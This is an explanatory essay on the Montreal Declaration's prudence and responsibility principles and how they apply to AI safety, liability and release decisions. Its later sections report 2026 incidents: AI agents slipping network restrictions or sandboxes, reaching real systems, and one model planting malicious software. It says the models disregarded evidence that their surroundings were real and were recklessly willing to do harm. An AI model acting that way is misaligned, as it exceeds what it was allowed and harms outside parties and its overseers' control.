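# The prudence and responsibility principles of the Montreal Declaration and their bearing on AI safety

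## What is the Montreal Declaration, and how did it come to ask for prudence and responsibility?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI. Université de Montréal began the project in November 2017, together with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funder, and launched the final text on 4 December 2018. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the Declaration is not binding and is meant to guide standards, legislation and regulation, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

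Principles 8 and 9 have the most bearing on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Principle 8, prudence, requires everyone who takes part in developing AI to exercise caution. They must foresee, as far as they can, the "adverse consequences" of using AI systems and take suitable steps to avoid them. Under principle 9, responsibility, building or using AI systems must not make human beings any less responsible when there is a decision to take. An "AI system" (AIS in the original) is any computing system that runs AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot.

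Principle 8 is called "caution" in the English table of contents and "prudence" on the page itself. The French version, Université de Montréal's *Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), uses "prudence". The Spanish version, Université de Montréal's *Declaración de Montreal para un desarrollo responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (2018), uses "precaución". This difference matters because "principio de precaución" is also the Spanish name of the precautionary principle, under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. A Spanish reader could easily take the heading for that rule. The English sentence under the heading contains a duty to look ahead and act, but nothing about how much certainty a developer needs before acting.

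### The authors and the signatories

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits 18 people. Many are philosophers, including Dilhac, Christine Tappolet, Jocelyn Maclure and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan. Vincent Gautrais and Catherine Régis are law professors. The computer scientists include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed the Montréal research institute Mila, and Joëlle Pineau, who taught at McGill University while directing Facebook's AI lab in the city. The rest came from fields such as design, public health and library science.

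The declaration is addressed to any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in the responsible development of AI, including people who want to contest unwise projects or alert the public. It is also addressed to politicians, whose citizens expect them to "anticipate the serious risks presented by AI development". Anyone may sign, and 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had done so according to slides by Abitbol (2021). By 2026 the number of organisations had reached 306, according to Université de Montréal's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*. They include a large Montréal hospital, Québec's order of notaries, the United Kingdom's Chartered Institute of Public Relations, an AI research centre in Hong Kong and private companies. A signature is a public statement of support and creates no legal duty.

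### The draft of 2017

On 2 and 3 November 2017 the university held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI. Travers (2017) reported in *Montreal Forum Tackles Ethics in AI* that about 400 people from AI, academia and government took part. The forum closed with a preliminary declaration by nine authors, including Bengio, all of whom were among the 18 authors the following year. It listed seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility) and gave a one-sentence principle for each. In a mid-term report published the following June, Université de Montréal (2018) explained that the drafters had deliberately kept the principles simple and consensual so that the public could interpret and complete them through debate.

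That debate took place mainly in 15 deliberation workshops, with over 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes how groups of five to eight people, each with a facilitator, discussed invented cases set in 2025. They first identified the ethical problems in a case, then proposed measures that Québec could take. One case concerned Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who can stay at home because a robot called Vigilo prepares her pills, talks with her and tracks her condition. Participants asked whether handing her care to a robot meant that her family and the medical staff were no longer responsible for her. Some form of that question came up throughout the consultation. Responsibility ranked first when the organisers tallied the values that participants treated as priorities.

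Most participants also wanted AI to remain a tool, with a human making the final decision. The two official accounts differ slightly on when this demand applies. The June report includes every application, while in the final report, *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) includes only cases in which fundamental interests are at stake.

People who did not attend a workshop could answer an online questionnaire or send in a brief. Only 83 people answered the questionnaire, and only about 15 briefs arrived. The philosopher Martin Gibert, one of the 18 authors, summarised both in *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (2018). He reported that a large majority of respondents rejected the idea of an autonomous weapon that kills a human being. Most also held the designers of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, rather than Tay itself, responsible for its racist messages.

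### How one principle became two

The 2017 responsibility principle was a duty to prevent risks, and it fell on the people who create them. In the English wording that Travers printed, the various players in AI development should "assume their responsibility by working against the risks arising from their technological innovations". The sentence contains nothing about who makes decisions or who takes the blame.

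In the 2018 text, that duty falls under prudence, and responsibility has become a principle about human beings and their decisions. The new wording is firmer, since "should" has become "must", but it may also be narrower. The draft covered the risks of the innovations themselves, whereas principle 8 covers the adverse consequences of *using* AI systems. The difference hardly matters for a medical scheduling program, but it might matter for a system that could do damage during training or testing, before it is put to use.

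The reason the organisers gave for adding prudence was that workshop participants had regularly raised the question of trust in the development of AI, which Dilhac and Abrassart tied closely to whether AI systems are reliable. This explains the new principle, but not why risk was removed from the old one. Gibert linked prudence to three of the draft's values (well-being, knowledge and responsibility), so the drafters seem to have brought together a concern that had been scattered. At least one critic, a local discussion group called the Montréal AI Ethics Meetup, had argued that the draft's intention to fight risks was not demanding enough and that those responsible should answer for the results.

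Another change has had less notice and may matter more for safety. The 2017 autonomy principle called for AI development to promote the autonomy of human beings and "control, in a responsible way, the autonomy of computer systems". The 2018 version kept only the first half, and concerns people's control over their own lives and surroundings. The closest clause to the dropped half is 5.7, under democratic participation, which requires that people can verify at all times that AI systems are doing what their makers programmed them to do. Verifying is weaker than controlling, because a person may see that a system has gone wrong and still be unable to stop it.

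Participants in the consultation had proposed stronger safeguards. Québec's order of engineers asked for shut-off or blocking devices to be built in at the design stage, so that people would keep control of an AI system when it failed. Participants in a discussion evening at the Université du Québec à Montréal wanted a rule that AI systems must not become entirely autonomous from human beings. Gibert observed that the briefs, on the whole, left the impression that people must watch AI systems closely or risk losing control of them. The Meetup partly disagreed and could imagine cases in which an AI system's autonomy served the general well-being. The risk these briefs describe is now called loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' and users' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The drafters were aware of this concern, but the final text has no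 clause on switching a system off or regaining control of it.

Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine complained in their brief that the organisers should have involved the public from the beginning. They feared that the draft's seven principles had steered the discussion and that the consultation would end up legitimating an existing document. The criticism has some force, because everyone who wrote the draft stayed on the team. But two principles count against its strongest version. Prudence was not in the draft, and the organisers traced it to the workshops. Sustainable development grew out of participants' worries about AI's use of natural resources. About 500 people attended the signing in December 2018, according to The Conversation's *The Montreal Declaration*.

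### Rules for reading the principles

The ten principles contain 62 clauses, and some clauses are in tension with others. Université de Montréal therefore printed a few rules of interpretation before them. The principles are not listed in order of importance, but a reader may give one more weight than another when circumstances call for it. Readers must interpret the principles consistently, and one principle's field of application generally limits another's. Different interpretations are possible if each is coherent. The principles can also be translated into political or legal language.

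Clause 5.10 says that AI research should remain open and accessible to all, while principle 8 allows restricting access to some dangerous algorithms. Openness and prudence limit each other here, and the reading rules neither give one priority by default nor provide a procedure for settling the conflict. They also offer no support for the view that preventing a disaster should override other values, beyond the permission to weigh principles according to circumstances.

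The drafters also called the Declaration "an open guidance document", which people should revise as knowledge and techniques develop. In the June report, the organisers estimated that major innovations in AI were arriving every two to five years, and wrote that it would be unreasonable to present the Declaration as final and complete. They wanted a permanent institution to carry on the deliberation. Yet the university has not published a revised edition. In July 2026 the web version, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, still had the ten principles of 2018, with the wording of principles 8 and 9 unchanged. Later work has applied the text. For instance, *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023), from a French-Canadian research project in the autumn of 2023, discusses how to put the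 Declaration's notion of responsibility into practice.

### The dangers in the preamble

The preamble opens with the benefits of AI for health, justice, wealth, public safety and the environment, and then turns to the risks. Intelligent machines can restrict people's choices, lower living standards, disrupt work and the job market, influence politics, clash with fundamental rights, worsen social and economic inequalities, and affect ecosystems and the climate. The first danger it names is "the illusion that we can master the future through calculations", and it adds that numbers cannot determine what has moral value or what is socially desirable. This warning is about people trusting algorithms too much, and it would hold even if every AI system worked as its designers intended.

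The Declaration, including its preamble, never uses the terms superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The preamble describes social and political harms, and the clauses of principle 8 address deliberate harm most explicitly. Those clauses refer to dual use ("double use" in the English text), which means that the same research or system can serve beneficial and harmful ends, and to misuse, which is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. The organisers had misuse in mind in June 2018 when they described a public fear that AI in the wrong hands could become a weapon of mass domination. Their examples were control over private life, concentration of capital and new forms of discrimination.

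In the introduction to the same report, Université de Montréal argued that calculation alone cannot settle moral ends and that an AI cannot reflect on them. If one ever did, it added, humanity would face a different problem, far more important than those of the day. The organisers then returned to the short and medium term, in which they foresaw only human intelligence setting the purposes of social life. The 2017 preamble still hinted at the larger worry, referring to the creation of autonomous, intelligent non-human agents that do not need their designers to carry out tasks. The final preamble refers instead to "autonomous systems capable of performing complex tasks".

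## What does the prudence principle require, and does it reach catastrophic risks?

Principle 8 contains a general duty to foresee and avoid harm, and five more specific clauses. Some of these clauses fit a catastrophe much better than others.

Clause 8.1 requires mechanisms that take account of dual use, in both public and private work, to limit harmful uses. It covers research as well as the development of AI systems, so a laboratory would have to consider misuse before it had anything to release. The drafters did not say what the mechanisms should be. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, looked to other fields for examples. In biology, specialist organisations classify microorganisms by how dangerous they are, and review boards assess studies on human subjects before they begin. They concede that early review is harder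 in AI because much of the research produces general capabilities with many possible uses.

Clause 8.2, discussed below, is about restricting public access to dangerous algorithms. Clause 8.3 requires AI systems to meet strict standards of reliability, security and integrity, and to undergo tests, before they reach the market. The tests must not endanger people, and public authorities and stakeholders must have access to them. Because the clause also covers free products, it seems to apply to a company that releases open weights, which means publishing a trained model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

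Clause 8.4 requires developers to preempt the misuse of user data and keep personal data confidential. This clause has the least to do with catastrophe, but it contrasts oddly with 8.2. The duty to preempt data misuse applies however likely the misuse is, whereas 8.2 attaches a probability condition to threats to public safety. The drafters may have treated the two differently because protecting data places little burden on outsiders, while restricting an algorithm takes something away from them.

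Clause 8.5 calls on public institutions and businesses to share errors and flaws publicly and worldwide, in sectors that pose a significant danger to "personal integrity and social organization". It covers flaws in AI systems and in "SAAD", apparently a French abbreviation left untranslated in the English text. The glossary gives the English equivalent as data acquisition and archiving systems, meaning any computing system that can collect and record data.

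### The probability condition

Under clause 8.2, it is prudent to restrict public access to an AI system's algorithm when misuse of the system "endangers public health or safety and has a high probability of occurrence". Both conditions must hold. The clause has no scale of severity, so a danger to ten people meets the first condition in the same way as a danger to ten million.

Suppose that one AI tool could help people tamper with insulin pumps, and that there is a 60% chance of somebody using it to kill 10 people. Another tool could help people design a virus, with a 0.1% chance of somebody using it to kill a million. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

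- pump tool: 0.6 × 10 = 6 deaths
- virus tool: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

Clause 8.2 covers only the pump tool, because the virus tool's 0.1% chance of misuse is not a high probability. Yet the virus tool has the larger expected loss, and this would remain true unless its chance of misuse fell below 6 in a million.

Restriction also has drawbacks. For example, doctors might need either tool to find treatments. If withholding a tool did as much harm as the loss of 100 lives, someone who compared expected losses would release the pump tool and withhold the virus tool, while someone who followed only 8.2 would do the opposite.

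The drafters can reasonably reply that clause 8.2 makes dangerous and likely misuse a sufficient condition for restriction, not a necessary one. Neither the general duty to anticipate harm nor clause 8.1 has a probability threshold. A developer who withheld the virus tool would not violate principle 8, and could fairly argue that withholding it was one of the "appropriate measures" that the general duty requires.

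The reply is logically correct, but I doubt it would settle much in practice. A company that wanted to release the virus tool could point out that the one clause on restricting access mentions only likely misuse, and that clause 5.10 calls for AI research to remain open to all.

The probability condition does guard against restrictions based on speculation. Nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of an event that has never happened. If the true probability for the virus tool were one in a million, its expected loss would be one death, and the pump tool would be the more urgent problem.

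### Prudence, precaution and "Big Bang, Low Bar"

The precautionary principle deals with this kind of ignorance, because under it people need not wait for certainty before acting. Its best-known form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, is limited to cost-effective measures. Precaution is triggered by the severity of the harm, whereas 8.2 applies only once a developer has grounds for calling misuse likely. If experts cannot agree whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, precaution already supports cheap protective measures, but 8.2 does not yet apply. The general duty in principle 8 is closer to precaution, but it omits the point about uncertainty that gives precaution its force. Yoshua Bengio has since appealed to precaution directly and asked developers to prove that their systems are safe.

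One weakness of precaution is that it gives no guidance on how improbable a disaster must be before people may ignore it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks.

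The argument is that some errors do more harm than others. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one may kill the patient. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. With a risk to the whole species, a false alarm does far less harm than a missed warning, so Price puts the heavier burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk.

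Price uses the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten humanity. The virus tool's 0.1% is 10,000 times higher. The comparison is loose because a flight and the release of an AI system are different units, but the gap is wide enough to allow for considerable error.

Clause 8.2 does not specify who estimates the probability of misuse, a gap that Price's other example illustrates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the rate at about 1 in 100. A developer's managers and engineers could differ just as widely about misuse.

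Still, Price's threshold is for taking a risk seriously. If a risk meets it, the developer must investigate and perhaps spend money on safeguards. Whether the developer should also withhold the system depends on what withholding it would achieve.

### Danger before a system reaches the market

The tests that clause 8.3 requires may come too late, and even a perfect probability rule would not fix that. The clause requires them before an AI system is "placed on the market", which made sense when the danger lay in what customers might do with a product. But an AI system that can act on a computer network may do damage earlier, while its developers are training it or their own staff are using it.

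An AI agent in an OpenAI training run on 20 September 2026 was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted this as the company's second halt in three months. When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

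None of this falls under 8.3, because the model was not being brought to market. The general duty covers more, but how much depends on what counts as "use". Staff who work with an unreleased model are plainly using it. A training run is less clear, but the glossary describes reinforcement learning as a technique by which an AI system "learns to act on its environment" during training, and a reader could reasonably call that use. The drafters' examples were Go and the video game Dota 2, where the system acts only within the game.

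OpenAI's practice now goes beyond clause 8.3, which corresponds only to external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The clause still works well for external deployment, where OpenAI has carried out the kind of check the drafters had in mind. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model had become more persistent at its tasks and OpenAI still had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

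### Openness against prudence

Clause 5.10, on open research, contains no exception for dangerous work. Clause 5.5 requires public authorities to open the code of their decision-making algorithms, except for algorithms that present "a high risk of serious danger if misused". That wording is better than 8.2's, because a "high risk" can include a small probability of enormous harm. But the exception applies only to code that public authorities use.

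Whittlestone and Ovadya start from the clash between 5.10 and 8.2. They allow that some people value openness so highly that they would reject any restriction on principle, but suspect that most disputes come down to different beliefs about the risks on each side, whether withholding works, and what future systems will be able to do. Their example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI declined to release in February 2019 for fear of malicious use. Some researchers supported the decision. Others attacked it, and one suggested that it was either futile or a way of generating hype.

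Of these disagreements, the one about future systems has changed the most. Whittlestone and Ovadya reasoned that if much more dangerous systems were coming soon, researchers should develop habits of careful publication early, even if GPT-2 did not need them. Such systems now exist. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest capabilities. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, but the case for restricting access is much stronger now.

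Researchers can now partly measure whether withholding works. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

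So a company that keeps a capability to itself can expect to delay its spread by some months. The delay may be longer for capabilities found only in unreleased models, which Raschka's method leaves out. Critics of the GPT-2 decision were right that others would catch up, but Whittlestone and Ovadya had already observed that a delay can make a real difference if people use it to build defences, as they commonly do in computer security. The value of restriction therefore depends heavily on what defenders do with the delay.

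### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and urged everyone to move to newer standards that do not share them. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

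Neither 8.2 nor 8.5 fits this case exactly. Clause 8.2 concerns the algorithm of an AI system, but the danger here comes from mathematics that an AI system helped to find. Clause 8.5 concerns flaws in AI systems and data systems. Data systems rely on encryption, so a flaw in the encryption comes close to being a flaw in the system. If both clauses are extended by analogy, 8.2 favours keeping the methods secret, while 8.5 favours making the flaw public.

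Clause 8.2 may still apply even though the companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, because that assurance presumably depends on the methods staying secret. If the companies published them, misuse could become likely very quickly. The "probability" in 8.2 makes most sense as the chance of misuse after release, and the clause would be clearer if the drafters had written that.

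Anthropic had acted differently in the summer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production, so publication endangered nobody. It also let outsiders check the work. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can share code that anyone can run. The secrecy in December prevented such checks and kept outside cryptographers from building on the methods.

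Coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, can reconcile the two clauses. The finder of a flaw tells the people who can fix it, gives them time, and then publishes the details. Clause 8.5 sets no deadline, so it allows such a delay. Clause 5.4 also requires developers to report security breaches to the relevant authorities, to stakeholders and to those affected. The joint statement was a partial disclosure. It told the public that a weakness exists and what to do about it, but the companies gave the technical findings to one government, which falls far short of sharing them "on a global scale".

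There is little time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Open-weight models lag by six or seven months in cybersecurity, so counting from the statement, that lag would run out in June or July. The margin may be larger, because unreleased models found the weaknesses, or smaller, because other laboratories have private models too. Hospitals and water plants will probably need longer than two rich AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August the two firms and more than 100 others had already warned of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses".

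### The case against restriction

Developers who withhold a capability from others still have it themselves. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that reduced openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI, and that laboratories might use the fear of misuse as an excuse for being less open. Several clauses of the Declaration support this worry. Under clause 6.2, AI development should help end domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. Clause 6.7 supports algorithms that people hold in common, and clause 7.6 warns against de facto monopolies. Restricting access under clause 8.2 is therefore in tension with these clauses as well as with 5.10.

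Price's argument also applies to the risk of one company or government having sole control of very powerful AI. If that could do lasting damage to a whole society, it is a large "bang" too, and the bar for taking it seriously should be just as low. Whittlestone and Ovadya's remedy is to have established institutions govern publication decisions, so that laboratories do not decide alone. Clause 5.3 includes a small part of this by giving public authorities and stakeholders access to code, even when it is private.

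Open models have benefits that hosted services cannot easily replace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. These examples are strong arguments against a general ban on open models, but weaker ones against 8.2, which would restrict particular algorithms that endanger public safety and would not affect a cassava model. The hard cases are large general models, because a language archive and a criminal can both use the same weights.

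In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that governments should prioritise resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think attempts to stop capable models from spreading are hard to enforce and leave the technology with a few companies, whose failures then matter more. They would place most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email filters that catch phishing messages. They also doubt that anyone has a sound basis for estimating the probability of unprecedented AI catastrophes, an objection that applies to both the virus tool's 0.1% and official forecasts.

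A lag of three to seven months supports their view on enforcement, and a policy that relied on secrecy alone would soon fail. But the cryptography case suggests that restriction and resilience can work together, since the companies are withholding the methods to give others time to replace the vulnerable systems. This works because the replacement already exists. It would work much less well for the virus tool, where a few months might not be enough to develop a vaccine, let alone produce and distribute it. The case for restricting access is strongest for harms of that sort, even when their probability is too low for clause 8.2 to apply.

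## Who answers for harm when an AI system acts on its own?

The prudence principle is about preventing harm, and Principle 9 covers who is responsible for harm that happens anyway. Its five clauses make three claims that are easy to confuse: nobody can hold a machine responsible (9.1); a human being should make the final decision (9.2), including any decision to kill (9.3); and some people deserve blame when an AI system does harm (9.4), while others do not (9.5).

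### What the clauses require

Under clause 9.1, only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions "stemming from recommendations made by AIS" and for the actions that follow. The clause rules out blaming the computer, but it does not settle which person is responsible, or whether anyone is. California has since put a similar idea into law. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that under Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the technology was to blame, though it can still argue that others share the responsibility.

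Clause 9.1 of the Montreal Declaration is about AI systems that advise people. It does not literally cover an AI agent that carries out a task by itself, because such an agent recommends nothing. The opening sentence of principle 9 does cover the agent, because it protects human responsibility whenever "decisions must be made".

Clause 9.2 requires a human being to take the final decision, freely and with the relevant information, when it affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. But the clause applies only "where time and circumstance permit". That exception makes sense for a car's emergency brake, but it could also come to cover most AI agents, because people use agents to save the time checking would take. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,000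 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue* by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026). A person approving every action would have had about ten seconds for each, day and night. The clause does not prohibit designing a system to run too fast for anyone to check.

Clause 9.3 has no such exception. Human beings must always make the decision to kill, and they may not transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. An air-defence crew with four seconds to react could let a machine shoot down a missile, but not an aircraft with a pilot aboard, even if people die because of the delay. This strict rule is consistent with the opposition to autonomous weapons expressed in the consultation.

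### Blame and the 51% threshold

*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes the problem behind clauses 9.4 and 9.5. People can fairly blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control its behaviour. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine usually can, and so can an operator who follows the manual. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither can predict what it will do. Blaming them would be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

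The argument may rest on too strict a standard of foresight for blame. A dog's owner can be blamed for a bite if they could have known that the dog bites, even if they could not have predicted whom it would bite. The gap in responsibility is widest when a kind of harm is new, and it narrows as people learn to expect that harm.

Clause 9.5 can produce a gap even when the harm is entirely familiar. If an AI system does damage, it is "not reasonable to place blame" on the people who developed or used it, provided that the system has proved reliable and they used it as intended. The glossary of Université de Montréal defines reliability as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance". Suppose that a hospital relies on an AI system for 10,000 decisions:

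- at 95% reliability: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 failures
- at 51% reliability: 10,000 × 0.49 = 4,900 failures

If the definition is read literally, nobody is to blame for any of them. It also assumes that guessing succeeds half the time on every task, although someone who guesses among ten possible diagnoses will be right only about 10% of the time. It counts a missed tumour and a needless second scan as one failure each.

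More charitably, "reliable" in 9.5 could mean reliable enough to satisfy clause 8.3, which requires "strict reliability" before an AI system reaches the market. The Declaration's own rules support this reading because they call for consistent interpretation. The hospital with the 51% system would then lose its protection. This is probably closer to what the drafters intended, but 8.3 contains no figure, so a developer looking for one would find only the 51%.

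There is a good case for the Declaration's position on the 500 failures at a 95% success rate. A surgeon who competently performs an operation with that success rate is not culpable for the 5% that fail, and nobody thinks surgery therefore has a responsibility gap. Clause 9.1 is consistent with this, because "only human beings can be held responsible" does not imply that some human being is always responsible.

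The surgeon comparison works less well for fast autonomous systems. Principle 9.2 does not require a human decision when there is no time for one, and 9.5 may then excuse everyone who built or used the system. Accountability could therefore be weakest for the systems that people supervise least.

### Compensation without blame

Blame is a moral judgement, and a court can order compensation without it. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The EU has had product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive extends these rules to AI and other software, as LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) explains. The directive also covers psychological harm.

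The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write them into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had prepared drafts. Some of those twelve have probably finished since, because Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules.

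The directive fills much of the gap that 9.5 leaves, but claimants still have to show a defect, even though they no longer have to prove fault. If a system that everyone knew to be 95% reliable fails as often as expected, its maker can argue that the 500 failures are not defects. Courts can help claimants with proof by ordering a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and by presuming a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one.

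Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the product's release was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. It could matter a great deal for AI systems whose behaviour surprises even their developers. Reed Smith reports that Germany keeps the defence while Finland will continue to exclude it, so the outcome of a claim might depend on which country's law applies.

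ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. It gives the example of JPMorgan leaving an agent's losses with the customer. Contract law may help some customers and insurance could help others. Yoshua Bengio has since called for compulsory insurance and licensing.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for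 a law that also covers testing and development, which the Product Liability Directive largely misses because it applies to products on the market or in service. Recent incidents have pushed that question to the front of the debate, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### Does a human final decision give people control?

Clause 9.2 is useful only if the person who makes the final decision can tell good advice from bad. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced,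 accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

Every radiologist in the experiment was free to overrule the suggestion, so the arrangement met the literal requirement of 9.2. If those rates carried over to the hospital's 500 wrong recommendations, very experienced reviewers would correct about 225 of them and inexperienced reviewers about 100. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment was not run in a clinic with real patients and wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be from a 95% reliable system. Correction rates could be higher or lower when errors are rarer. For example, people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

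The result is also awkward for 9.1, which places responsibility on the human being who accepted the recommendation. That person may be a junior doctor with many patients waiting, while the people who chose the system and set the workload are further from the decision. The requirement in 9.2 that the decision be "free and informed" is the best protection against this. A hospital that took it seriously would give reviewers time, training and the evidence behind each recommendation, and would measure how often they catch mistakes.

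### The four incidents at Anthropic

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, no human took the final decision. Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each run, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without further human input, according to Anthropic's September alignment assessment. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

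Clause 9.5 does not excuse anyone here. Anthropic intended the models to work in a sealed simulation, so it was not using them as intended once they were online. No one had proved them reliable either, since the purpose of such tests is to find out how a model behaves.

Clause 9.4 fits better because it makes people responsible if they authorise an AI system to commit a crime or offence, or "demonstrate negligence" by allowing it. Anthropic authorised attacks on invented targets, not on real companies, so a case under this clause would have to show negligence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) supplies much of the evidence. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew that the internet connection was open. But Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, monitoring logs in real time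 and reviewing transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, which is normal in such tests but makes containment more important.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for repairing a process, but it is not an admission of negligence, and a court might divide the responsibility differently.

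The models' own conduct complicates the question of responsibility. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised this view in September, after finding that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had shown a reckless willingness to do harm to complete the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

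Under principle 9, this recklessness cannot take blame away from human beings, but it could add to their blame if they had reason to expect it. Anthropic had described milder forms of the behaviour in earlier models, but it saw no warning of anything so severe in its pre-release audits, and it has not found a single root cause in training. This part looks like Matthias's gap, but the open connection is still enough for 9.4, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed.

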